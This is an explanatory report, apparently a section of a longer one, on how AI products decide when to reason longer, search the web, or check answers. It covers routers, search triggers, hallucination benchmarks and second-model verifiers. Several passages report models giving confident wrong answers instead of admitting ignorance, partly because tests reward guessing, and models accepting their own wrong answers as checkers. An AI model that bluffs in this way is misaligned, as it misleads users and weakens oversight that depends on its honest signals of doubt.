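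One defence of these changes is that the fast answers improved. On financial, medical and legal questions that called for factual detail, OpenAI found that responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the old default, and 68% less common with Sol. If the old error rate had been 10%, Luna's would be 3.8%. Fewer errors leave less for slower reasoning to correct, so an automatic switch that was useful in 2025 may not justify its delays a year later. This argument is good for everyday questions, but where an uncaught error is a thousand times worse than the delay of extra checking, a 3.8% error rate is still far too high to skip the check.

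Another defence is that some of the decision has moved into the models. OpenAI planned from the start to merge the router's functions into a single model. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, did a little extra reasoning on harder questions. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October 2026, can start an answer while it is still reasoning and then add to it. This addresses much of the complaint about speed, but a user who leaves after reading the first lines will miss anything added later.

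The release notes through October 2026 don't report how many people press Think. If free users' use of reasoning fell back to its level before the router, at least 60,000 fewer people per million would get a reasoned answer on a given day. A prominent button may have prevented some of that fall.

### Google's automatic choice for free users

Google changed free access to its Gemini chatbot in October 2026, and early reports disagreed about what the change was. On 6 October, Engadget's *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* reported, citing a notice on Google's support page, that free users would lose the two stronger models, Flash and Pro, and that all their questions would go to the cheapest, Flash-Lite.

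Six days later, Digital Trends' *Gemini’s free tier now forces users into automatic model selection* reported that a single "Auto" option had replaced the menu of models in people's accounts. Auto used Flash-Lite for most requests but could move a harder one to Flash or Pro. If users turned Auto off, every answer came from Flash-Lite. Google may have revised its plan, or the notice may have covered only the models users could select, not every model that might answer them. The later report is the better guide to what free users received because it describes the product after the change began reaching them.

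By that account, free ChatGPT users get more reasoning only if they ask for it, while free Gemini users get a stronger model only if Google's system selects one. Gemini users can influence how long the model works by setting the effort to low, medium or high, but free users can't choose the stronger model, even when they know that the answer will decide a medical question.

### Who pays for each switch

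Both arrangements save the provider money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that OpenAI was counting on many free users never checking which model they had. Cost is a legitimate reason to limit reasoning, since nobody can give unlimited computing to people who pay nothing. But the company pays for every automatic switch, while the user bears most of the loss when the switch doesn't happen.

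The first section's cost rule shows the effect. Let q be the chance that slower reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, L the user's loss from the wrong answer, w the cost of the user's wait and k the cost of the computing. Counting everyone's costs, switching is worthwhile when

q > (w + k) ÷ L

The company pays all of k, but it feels only a share s of the user's gains and losses, through cancelled subscriptions or fewer visits. It therefore comes out ahead only when

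q > w ÷ L + k ÷ (s × L)

If L is 50 and w and k are each 1, all invented values, the first threshold is 4%. If the company bears a tenth of its users' gains and losses (s = 0.1), the second is 22%, and the company has no financial reason to switch on questions that fall between the two. Whenever s is below 1, the company's threshold is higher, so it has a reason to trigger the switch less often than would be best overall.

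Users have the opposite incentive. On a free or flat-rate plan they pay none of k, so in this example they would gain by asking for slow reasoning whenever q exceeded 2%. That is a fair argument for usage limits. But before the router, fewer than one in a hundred free users used a reasoning model on a typical day, so the incentive is a poor reason to expect overuse.

The history only partly fits the incentive. OpenAI launched a router that increased the use of its expensive models, which a company concerned only with computing costs would not have done. Competition and reputation presumably raise s. But OpenAI withdrew the automatic switch in the order that cost would predict, first for free and Go users and later for Plus and Pro, and kept a setting for businesses, though businesses may also be more patient. In April 2026 it introduced "Fast answers" on all plans, which automatically gives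 a quicker reply to common questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. Users can turn it off. By that autumn, ChatGPT on individual plans could switch automatically to faster answers but, except in safety cases, not to a higher thinking level.

The best argument for the withdrawal is user control, because only users know what an answer is for and how long they can wait. But users can have that control without losing the automatic switch. From March to September 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers could leave automatic switching on, turn it off or select more reasoning themselves. Horvitz's program similarly let users adjust its thresholds. Subscribers still couldn't see how often ChatGPT switched automatically or how many errors the switch missed. OpenAI could publish both rates by rerunning a random sample of fast answers through the slower model and grading both answers.

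## How a system decides when to search the web

ChatGPT no longer switches automatically to slower reasoning on individual plans, but it still searches the web without being asked. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) explains that ChatGPT chooses whether to search based on the question, and that users can also start a search by clicking an icon. Paying subscribers got the feature on 31 October 2024, and by February 2025 people could use it without an account. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may still search when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also pick Search from a menu or have ChatGPT redo an answer with web results.

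A question can need a search even when it doesn't need current information. A system has to search for last night's football score because the match took place after the model's training ended. It may also need to search for a court ruling from 1932 if the model would otherwise get it wrong.

In companies and universities, administrators can overrule both the user and the system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that administrators can turn off web search, after which ChatGPT will not search even if a user asks it to.

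Searching before answering can prevent errors that a check would otherwise have to catch, though it is not strictly a check because there is no output yet to compare with anything. Either the user or the system still has to decide when to search. A system can make the mistake of searching when it doesn't need to, which researchers call over-searching, or of answering without a search it needed, which they call under-searching.

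### Tool calls and scores

The usual design is a learned tool call. The developer gives the model a description of a search tool, and the model can write a search request instead of the next part of its answer. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. The model can then answer or request another search. For questions that need several sources, OpenAI's developer guide recommends a reasoning model, which can refine its searches as it reads the results.

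Models learn during training when to search. *Search Wisely* (Peilin Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Search-R1, a research system. The model practises on questions with known answers and earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward does not depend directly on whether a search was necessary, so this training gives the model little reason to avoid needless searches as long as its final answer is right.

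Google offered developers a more explicit trigger in 2024, called dynamic retrieval. Gemini gave each question a score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* defines as how likely information from Google Search is to help answer it. If the score reached a threshold set by the developer, the software searched. The default threshold was 0.3. Google's guide gave five examples:

| Question | Score | Google's comment | Search at 0.3? |
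|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about peonies | 0.13 | No search needed | No |
| Suggest a toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 | No search needed | Yes |
| Give a recipe for an Asian-inspired guacamole | 0.55 | Helpful but not required | Yes |
| What is Agent Builder, and how does Google bill for searches in it? | 0.72 | Search required | Yes |
| Who won the latest Formula 1 grand prix? | 0.97 | Search required | Yes |

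The default therefore started a search for the toy question, which Google said didn't need one. That is defensible if searches cost little. Under Horvitz's rule, if the score were an accurate probability that a search would help, the threshold should equal the cost of a search divided by the benefit of a helpful one. A threshold of 0.3 would suit a product where a helpful search is worth a little over three times its cost. A product that answers medication questions should set the threshold close to zero.

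Google advised developers to collect typical questions, sort them by score and choose a threshold that suited their product. A company can therefore set the threshold to reflect the general stakes of its users' questions, but the threshold can't distinguish a novelist from a nurse when both ask about the same lethal dose.

Google based the score on whether a question would benefit from up-to-date information. This gives it one advantage over measures of doubt, because a question about the latest grand prix gets a high score even if the model is confident in its answer. But the score might be low for a question about an old fact that the model gets wrong.

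### Looking for doubt in the draft

Other triggers respond to signs that the model is unsure. In FLARE, which Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model drafts its next sentence, and the software checks the probability of each token in it. If every probability clears a threshold, the sentence stays. If any falls below it, the software uses the draft to write a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

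Suppose the draft is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", the threshold is 0.4, and the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.35 and every other token more than 0.9. FLARE searches before it keeps the sentence. This is closer to a real check than searching before answering, because there is a draft to compare with the search results. FLARE can also search at any point in a long answer where the model becomes unsure. But as with the word shading in Villavicencio's experiment, a low probability may reflect only a choice between two good words, and FLARE would then search needlessly.

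Akari Asai and colleagues took a different approach with Self-RAG (2024), training a model to write special markers along with its text. The model learned the markers from training text in which another model had inserted them, so it predicts them like any other token. One marker indicates whether to fetch documents, and the software can decide by comparing that marker's probability with a threshold. Other markers grade whether a fetched passage is relevant and whether it supports the sentence the model wrote. This grading is unusual, since most search triggers only determine whether to search.

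A system can also ask the model whether it needs to search. *MetaRAG* (2026) uses a prompt that shows the model the question and any search results so far. The model answers "yes" if it has enough knowledge to answer confidently and "no" if it needs to search. This requires no special training, but the reliability of the reply depends on how well the model judges its own knowledge.

### Ten answers to the same question

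A model that is unsure of a fact will often give different answers when someone asks for it repeatedly. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much those answers disagree. The software asks the question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and groups the answers by meaning. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" go in the same group. If the groups contain shares p₁ to pₖ of the answers, the entropy is

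H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. When every answer means the same thing, H is 0.

Suppose ten answers to one question split 5/3/2 among three years. The groups contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322 to the entropy, for a total of about 1.03 nats. If nine of the ten answers to a second question agree and one differs, the groups contribute 0.095 and 0.230, for a total of about 0.33. With a threshold of 0.7, the software runs a web search for the first question but not the second.

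| How ten answers split | Entropy in nats | Search at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | No |
| 9/1 | 0.33 | No |
| 5/5 | 0.69 | No |
| 7/2/1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 5/3/2 | 1.03 | Yes |

A plausible threshold can easily miss a 5/5 split. The entropy of two groups is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 never searches when the model's answers fall into only two groups. If the answers in a 5/5 split are two different years, at least five of the ten must be wrong. Yet the system does search on a 7/2/1 split, where the leading answer has more support. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch the 5/5 split, as well as 6/4 and 7/3.

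Grouping answers by meaning avoids FLARE's problem with harmless choices of words. But the model has to write ten answers to decide whether to search once, which can easily take more computation than the search. In 2024 Jannik Kossen and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer, which takes much less computation.

The more serious problem is that if the model gives the same wrong year ten times, the entropy is 0 and no search starts.

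### Searching too much and too little

Peilin Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in Search-R1 and a similar system, R1-Searcher. Each ran on a model that is small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as who directed a film and then where that person was born.

The researchers looked for needless searches by asking the models to answer from memory each step they had searched for. R1-Searcher could do so for 20.2% of its searches and Search-R1 for 27.7%. The researchers looked for missed searches by grading the steps the models had completed without searching. R1-Searcher got 63% of those steps wrong and Search-R1 got 34% wrong. Some of these mistakes may have come from bad reasoning rather than a missing fact, so the figures may overstate how many errors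 a search would have prevented. Even so, the models clearly skipped many searches they should have run.

Peilin Wu and colleagues then changed the reward, borrowing FLARE's idea of looking at the least probable token. A correct answer that involved searching now counted only if every token in the model's search requests had a probability above 0.4. In a smaller model, the share of steps without a search that contained errors fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, and the share of needless searches fell from 21.1% to 19.9%. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the exact threshold mattered little.

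Whether a question needs a search depends on the model as well as the question. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four small models 817 factual questions, ten times each, without a search tool. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted that question as needing a search for that model. They then provided the tool and recorded whether the model used it. Between 30.8% and 41.8% of the decisions were wrong, and every model sometimes searched unnecessarily and sometimes failed to search when it needed to.

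Their counts also show how well each model chose when to search, which matters more than the total. Llama-3.1-8B chose best, searching on 43% of the questions where it needed to and 21% of those where it didn't. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 40% and 34%, so whether it searched depended little on whether it needed to. In the first section's worked example, a trigger as good as Llama's would lower the total cost from 500 to only about 443, while the trigger used there lowers it to 310. The definition of need is strict, though, and a model that is right nine times out of ten loses little by not searching.

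Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that it often contained information about the need for a search that the models weren't using. They traced most of the mistakes to the step between that signal and the decision to search, though the signal was weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Telling a model to avoid unnecessary tool calls, or to reason first about whether it needed one, gave limited control, but a simple predictor that read the model's internal state cut needless calls without losing accuracy on the hard tasks.

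### What a model's choices are worth

*To Call or Not to Call* (Qinyuan Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared letting models choose when to search with never searching and always searching. In the main test, seven models described 500 people, places and other things mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model scored the answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The researchers also worked out the best choices in hindsight by taking the better of the two answers to each question, with and without a search.

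The table covers four of the seven models. Percentages show how often each model searched. The column for random searching shows what the model would have scored if it had searched just as often but on randomly chosen questions, calculated from its scores when it never searched and when it always searched.

| Model | Never | Always | Own choice | Random, same rate | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
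| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-OSS-120B chose fairly well when to search. It searched 30% of the time and got nearly three-quarters of the improvement that searching every time would have brought. Mistral never searched, and the three models missing from the table searched at least 92% of the time, so they hardly made a choice.

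GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven models, searched about a third of the time and scored no better than if it had never searched. With the best choices in hindsight, it would have searched only slightly more often (39% of the time) and scored 0.94. So it searched about the right amount, but on the wrong questions. According to Qinyuan Wu and colleagues, it both searched unnecessarily and failed to search when it needed to.

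The gap of 0.09 makes GPT-5.5 look worse than it was. Its answers varied somewhat between attempts, so choosing the better of two attempts raises the score even if searching makes no difference. No trigger could close that part of the gap, because it comes from chance. GPT-5.5 also gained only 0.01 from searching every time, so it had little opportunity to show skill in choosing when to search, at least on average.

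None of the seven models scored higher when deciding for itself whether to search than when searching every time. On this evidence, the reason to let a model decide is to save time and money, and that reason is strong for GPT-OSS-120B but weak for Mistral.

Qinyuan Wu and colleagues distinguish need (the model can't answer well alone) from utility (a search would improve the answer). In the cost rule, need depends on p, the chance of an error, while utility also depends on d, the chance that the search fixes it. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict each from the models' internal activity. In most cases, the classifiers predicted need better than the models did when asked. The classifiers could barely predict utility, because utility depends on what the search engine will return and what the model will do with it.

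The need classifier's benefits were uneven. Qwen3-30B-IT, one of the models that nearly always searched, was limited to searching on 40% of the questions. It scored 0.78 when the classifier chose those questions and 0.74 when it searched on the first ones for which it requested a search. For Mistral, searching on the 73% of questions the classifier selected raised the score from 0.70 to 0.79. Searching on a random 73% would have done about as well, because Mistral needed to search more and almost any rule that made it do so would have helped.

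### When a search makes the answer worse

A web search can make an answer worse, but the cost rule treats a needless check only as a waste of time. Qinyuan Wu and colleagues made GPT-OSS-120B search on all 500 questions and sorted its accuracy into low, middle and high bands. Searching moved 154 answers to a higher band, left 290 in the same band and moved 56 to a lower one. About a third of the 150 answers that had been in the high band without a search got worse.

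Some questions have no answer that a search could find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). A good reply admits that nobody knows, corrects the assumption or asks what the user meant.

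With search, the models got 68.8% of the answerable questions right, up from 55.5% without it. But the share of unanswerable questions that they properly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, so the harm to a typical model was much smaller than the gain on answerable questions.

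Xie and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the harm, which is that people rarely write web pages about what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models found for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. The models declined to answer at least 89% of the time when a search returned only such documents, but less than 20% of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer. The researchers didn't assign the documents at random, so the models may have declined more often partly because the questions that brought up these warnings were more obviously unanswerable.

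The researchers raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from none to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at about seven and then levelled off, while its performance on unanswerable questions kept getting worse and its costs kept rising. Prompts that reminded the models they could decline, gave them examples or had them first assess whether the question was answerable worked better. These prompts raised the share of unanswerable questions that six of the models declined by an average of 11.5 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two.

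All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may search more sensibly. In June 2025, however, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT search with smarter answers and image search* reported a related problem in ChatGPT. An update let it run several searches at once for complex questions, but it sometimes reasoned at unnecessary length about simple ones.

### Errors that come without doubt

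FLARE, semantic entropy and the prompt in *MetaRAG* all rely on the model's own uncertainty, so they miss errors the model is confident about, just as users miss errors they don't suspect. When a model learns a common misconception from its training text, the same training makes it confident in that misconception. It then gives the misconception a high probability, repeats it in all ten samples and reports that it has enough knowledge to answer.

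Adjusting the threshold can't fix this. Suppose the model repeats four of the ten wrong answers in the worked example every time it is asked. The trigger will miss those four at any threshold that doesn't make the system search on every question. Lowering the threshold only adds searches on questions where the model's answers vary, and once those searches cover the other six errors, any further ones are unnecessary.

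Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Its test covers business, health, law, software and other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the questions to be independent of documents and tools, so they test what a model can recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

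wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering partially, when it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November 2026, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at the start of that month, 4%. For every 100 questions that each model failed to answer correctly, a trigger that searched whenever the model declined or gave a partial answer would start at most 41 searches for Astra and 96 for Argon.

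The test offers no search tool, so these rates don't measure missed searches. A model that guesses when it can't search may well search when it can, and ChatGPT can search without first answering "I don't know." But if a model rarely shows that it lacks an answer, a search trigger that depends on such signs has fewer to detect.

A model that gets more questions right can also be worse at signaling which ones it can't answer. At the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would be better for someone who can't look anything up and can tolerate errors. Carbon would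 be more useful with a search engine available, since each question it left unanswered could trigger a search.

Models guess partly because of how developers test them. If a right answer scores a point and a wrong one loses none, a model does best by answering every question, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched the test. Under its net score, a wrong answer cancels a right one, so a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. But better tests won't remove every confident error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of training would produce some errors even if the training text contained none.

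Guessing can fall sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. In October it removed questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% isn't evidence that guessing has increased.

A trigger that doesn't depend on the model's doubt can avoid some of these blind spots. Google's score could flag a question because of its subject. A product could also search whenever a court case or a dose comes up, as a careful user would. The need classifiers that Qinyuan Wu and colleagues trained are another option, because they learned from graded answers. A question that the model always got wrong counted as needing a search, however confident the model was. But the classifiers could recognise such questions only if confident errors leave a trace in the model's internal activity,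 and the results for factual questions suggest that these errors sometimes don't.

### What a search leaves unchecked

Even a well-timed search does not check the finished answer. The page it finds may be wrong, like the websites about elephants and mirrors in Yazan's experiment. The model can also misread an accurate page, by taking a figure from the wrong year or leaving out a condition.

Even where GPT-OSS-120B clearly needed help, searching moved only 44% of its answers to a higher band. Qinyuan Wu and colleagues didn't separate the reasons the others didn't move up, which could include poor sources, misreadings and searches that found nothing relevant.

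According to Google's developer guide, when Gemini searched the web, the software tried to link the answer to its sources by returning a list of pages for each passage, with a confidence score for each page. In Google's example, four pages supported a sentence about the 2024 Wimbledon champion, each with a score of 0.97. Like the green highlights of the double-check button, the score indicates whether a page matches the sentence, not whether the page is right.

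OpenAI warns on its help page that search results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". It advises users to open the cited source, make sure it supports the answer, and see how old it is. So the system decides when to search but leaves users to check the result, and the studies of links in the third section suggest that few do.

GPT-6 can start an answer while it is still reasoning, which may add a further complication. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI gives GPT-6 an Intelligent UI to dial up chatbot's interactive outputs* quotes OpenAI confirming that ChatGPT can "interleave thinking with answering". The newspaper adds that GPT-6 builds its answer from its knowledge and what it has found so far. That would allow it to write the opening while a search is still running, but OpenAI's statement doesn't mention web search, so it doesn't confirm this.

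According to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 6 to all ChatGPT users with 'Intelligent UI'*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Instant starts answering 44% sooner on average than GPT-5.6 Instant. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 finds supporting information more reliably. If the model does write while it searches, its first sentences will rest on memory alone, and the user may read them before the search finds a page that contradicts them. ChatGPT would then have to point out its mistake, because giving the right figure in a later paragraph without comment would leave the wrong one at the top.

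## Checks that run on every answer

A product can also check every finished answer before the user sees it, often by passing it to a second model. That way, nobody has to suspect an error or predict which questions are hard. But the check can still miss errors, and someone has to deal with whatever it flags.

### A second model reviews the draft

Microsoft built such a check into Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that searches the web and a company's own files and writes long reports. It announced the feature, called Critique, on 30 March 2026 in a blog post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). One model plans the work, searches and writes a draft. A second model then looks for gaps, favours reputable sources, requires a precise citation for every key claim and produces an improved report. In its instructions, Microsoft identifies the drafter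 as OpenAI's GPT and the reviewer as Anthropic's Claude. At launch, Critique ran whenever the model menu was set to "Auto", so people got a review without asking for one.

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks based on real requests. Compared with Researcher using a single model, Critique raised the score for breadth and depth of analysis the most, by 3.33 points, followed by presentation at 3.04 and factual accuracy at 2.58. The scores don't show how many wrong claims the reviewer removed, or whether it added any. Microsoft also gave no result for GPT reviewing its own draft, so some of the gain may come from having a second pass, whichever company's model does it.

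If Microsoft's notice to administrators is right, Critique went from an always-on check to a user-triggered one within a month. In the notice, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), Microsoft first wrote that drafts would go through Critique when "Auto" was selected, then changed "Auto" to "Critique" on 29 April. The instructions also have users pick Critique from a menu. However, Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Critique as automatic.

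Administrators also have a say, because they must allow Claude before anyone can use Critique. In August the feature was still in early access. Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026) listed general release for December, five months later than originally planned.

### One claim at a time

Many research systems check an answer claim by claim. They split the answer into statements that can each be right or wrong on their own, retrieve passages about each one, and have a model judge whether the passages support it. They then rewrite the refuted claims or flag them for the reader. In a similar early method, chain-of-verification, by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues, a model writes fact-checking questions about its own draft, answers them and revises the draft.

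Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell developers ready-made versions of the judging step, usually called groundedness checks. These score how well a set of documents supports an answer. The developer decides whether to run the check and whether users see the result.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder when the source doesn't mention the claim than when it contradicts it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested how well models could compare claims about court decisions with the full text of the decisions. GLM-4.7, the best model at rejecting contradicted claims, accepted 1.18% of them, but it accepted 9.55% of the claims that did not appear in the decision.

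In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European heart-disease guidelines from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each claim with up to five retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that the cheaper model had refuted, in up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

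Of the 606 claims refuted in the first round, only 284 (47%) contradicted the guideline, according to a manual review in which a doctor confirmed the errors. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, and the checker had misjudged them. The remaining 87 matched another source or a different version of the guideline.

The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. Two of the five put the threshold for a type of fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The sample deliberately included extra doubtful claims. After correcting for that, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong (95% CI 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 450. The checker caught 284 errors, so it detected roughly 39% of the total, though the confidence interval allows for anything from 23% to 75%.

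Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors remained in 1.7% of final answers. But that figure covers only claims the checker was still refuting when the process stopped. Counting the false claims it had accepted would add roughly one error for every four answers.

Rewriting properly corrected 38 of the 59 distinct errors that the checker caught, but it also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had refuted by mistake. A pipeline that only flagged claims would have left those 15 unchanged, but readers would have had to sort the correct flags from the false ones.

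### Sixteen real errors in 65 flags

When most claims are right, even a fairly accurate checker can raise more false flags than correct ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that a checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. It flags 16 wrong claims and 49 right ones, so only about a quarter of its 65 flags are correct.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are wrong, d the share of wrong claims that the checker flags and f the share of right claims that it flags, then

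share of flags that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 2%, the second term in the denominator easily swamps the first, so f matters far more than it seems to.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports d and f for models that had to spot invented or garbled references in scientific papers, and treats 2% as a realistic share of bad references. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports the same two rates for invented content in scientific peer reviews. The table applies these rates to 1,000 items, 20 of them wrong.

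| Checker | Wrong items flagged (of 20) | Right items flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, references | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, references | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, references | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, peer reviews | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Specially trained Qwen3-32B, peer reviews | 20 | 217 | 8% |

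Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about one good reference in six but only about one good item in 330 in the peer reviews. A company therefore can't take a checker's false-alarm rate from one task and assume it for another. (The detection rates for peer reviews rest on only 20 real errors.)

The models in the table judged the references from memory, but letting them look references up didn't solve the problem. With database searches, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the bad references instead of 84%, but it also flagged 48% of the good ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked the paper, and every database lacks some real papers. Kayoon Kim and colleagues point out that flagging a reference in this way means accusing a named author, so they recommend that a person check each flag before anyone acts on it.

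Flags that are mostly false can still save a lot of work. Someone who looks up the 65 flagged claims in the worked example finds 16 errors, while 65 claims picked at random would contain about one. The machine checks everything, and its flags trigger human checks. This gets less efficient as drafts improve. If only five claims in 1,000 are wrong, the same checker raises about 54 flags, and four of them point to real errors.

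### When the checker makes the same mistake

Checking an answer with a second model helps little if both models make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

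Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that recent models tend to make mistakes on the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. At those error rates, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% or so if their errors were independent. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make all good judges appear wrong on the same questions.

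Having a model check its own answers seems to work less well than having a different model check them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though the researchers hid where the answers came from. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family of models and least when a model checked its own work. This supports Microsoft's choice to pair GPT with Claude. However, Lu and colleagues tested open models of modest size, and the results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that the advantage may shrink among the strongest models.

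A better remedy is to give the checker a source. The models in these experiments mostly had to rely on what they had learned. A claim-by-claim pipeline supplies the relevant passage, so a model that misremembers a threshold can still read the right one. Masimov's experiment includes a good test of this. The researchers later had GPT-5.4, which had written the answers, judge its own claims against the retrieved passages. It refuted 234 of the 284 errors, and three of the five errors that the doctor had found among the accepted claims. The 284 may have been relatively easy to catch, since another model had already caught them.

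But GPT-5.4 also repeated 113 of the cheaper model's 235 mistaken refutations. Both models had the same passage, though possibly not the right one, and misjudged the claim. Supplying a source seems to help more with recall errors than with misreadings.

### Seconds, cents and twenty-minute reviews

An always-on check also delays the many answers that had nothing wrong with them. *Enoki* (2026) reports timings for three claim-by-claim methods that use a small model to split sentences. Two took about a second per sentence. The third, Claimify, took 12 seconds, nearly all of it spent splitting the sentence into claims. A seven-sentence answer would take between about seven seconds and almost a minute and a half to check, unless the software handles several sentences at once. Someone who asked a chatbot for a quick fact would notice even the shorter wait.

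The money matters less, since answering a question and running the answer through the pipeline once cost about 1.7 cents in Masimov's experiment. Retrieving passages instead of feeding in whole documents keeps the cost down. In *Peerify* (2026), a system that checks claims in peer reviews, this cut the text the model had to process from about 21,000 tokens per claim to 2,200.

Reviewing computer code can cost roughly a thousand times as much as that heart-guideline check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service in which several AI agents take about 20 minutes, on average, to examine a proposed change to a program. A typical review costs $15 to $25, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content*. When Anthropic used the service on its own code, it reported at least one finding for 84% of changes longer than 1,000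 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored others they thought were wrong without marking them.

That can be worth paying for a change to a payment system but wasteful for a spelling correction. Anthropic reduces the waste by giving trivial changes a lighter review. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, customers can also choose to run reviews when someone proposes a change, every time they update it, or only on request. Anthropic bills for reviews separately, so it earns more when customers check more, whereas OpenAI has the opposite incentive with ChatGPT's automatic switch.

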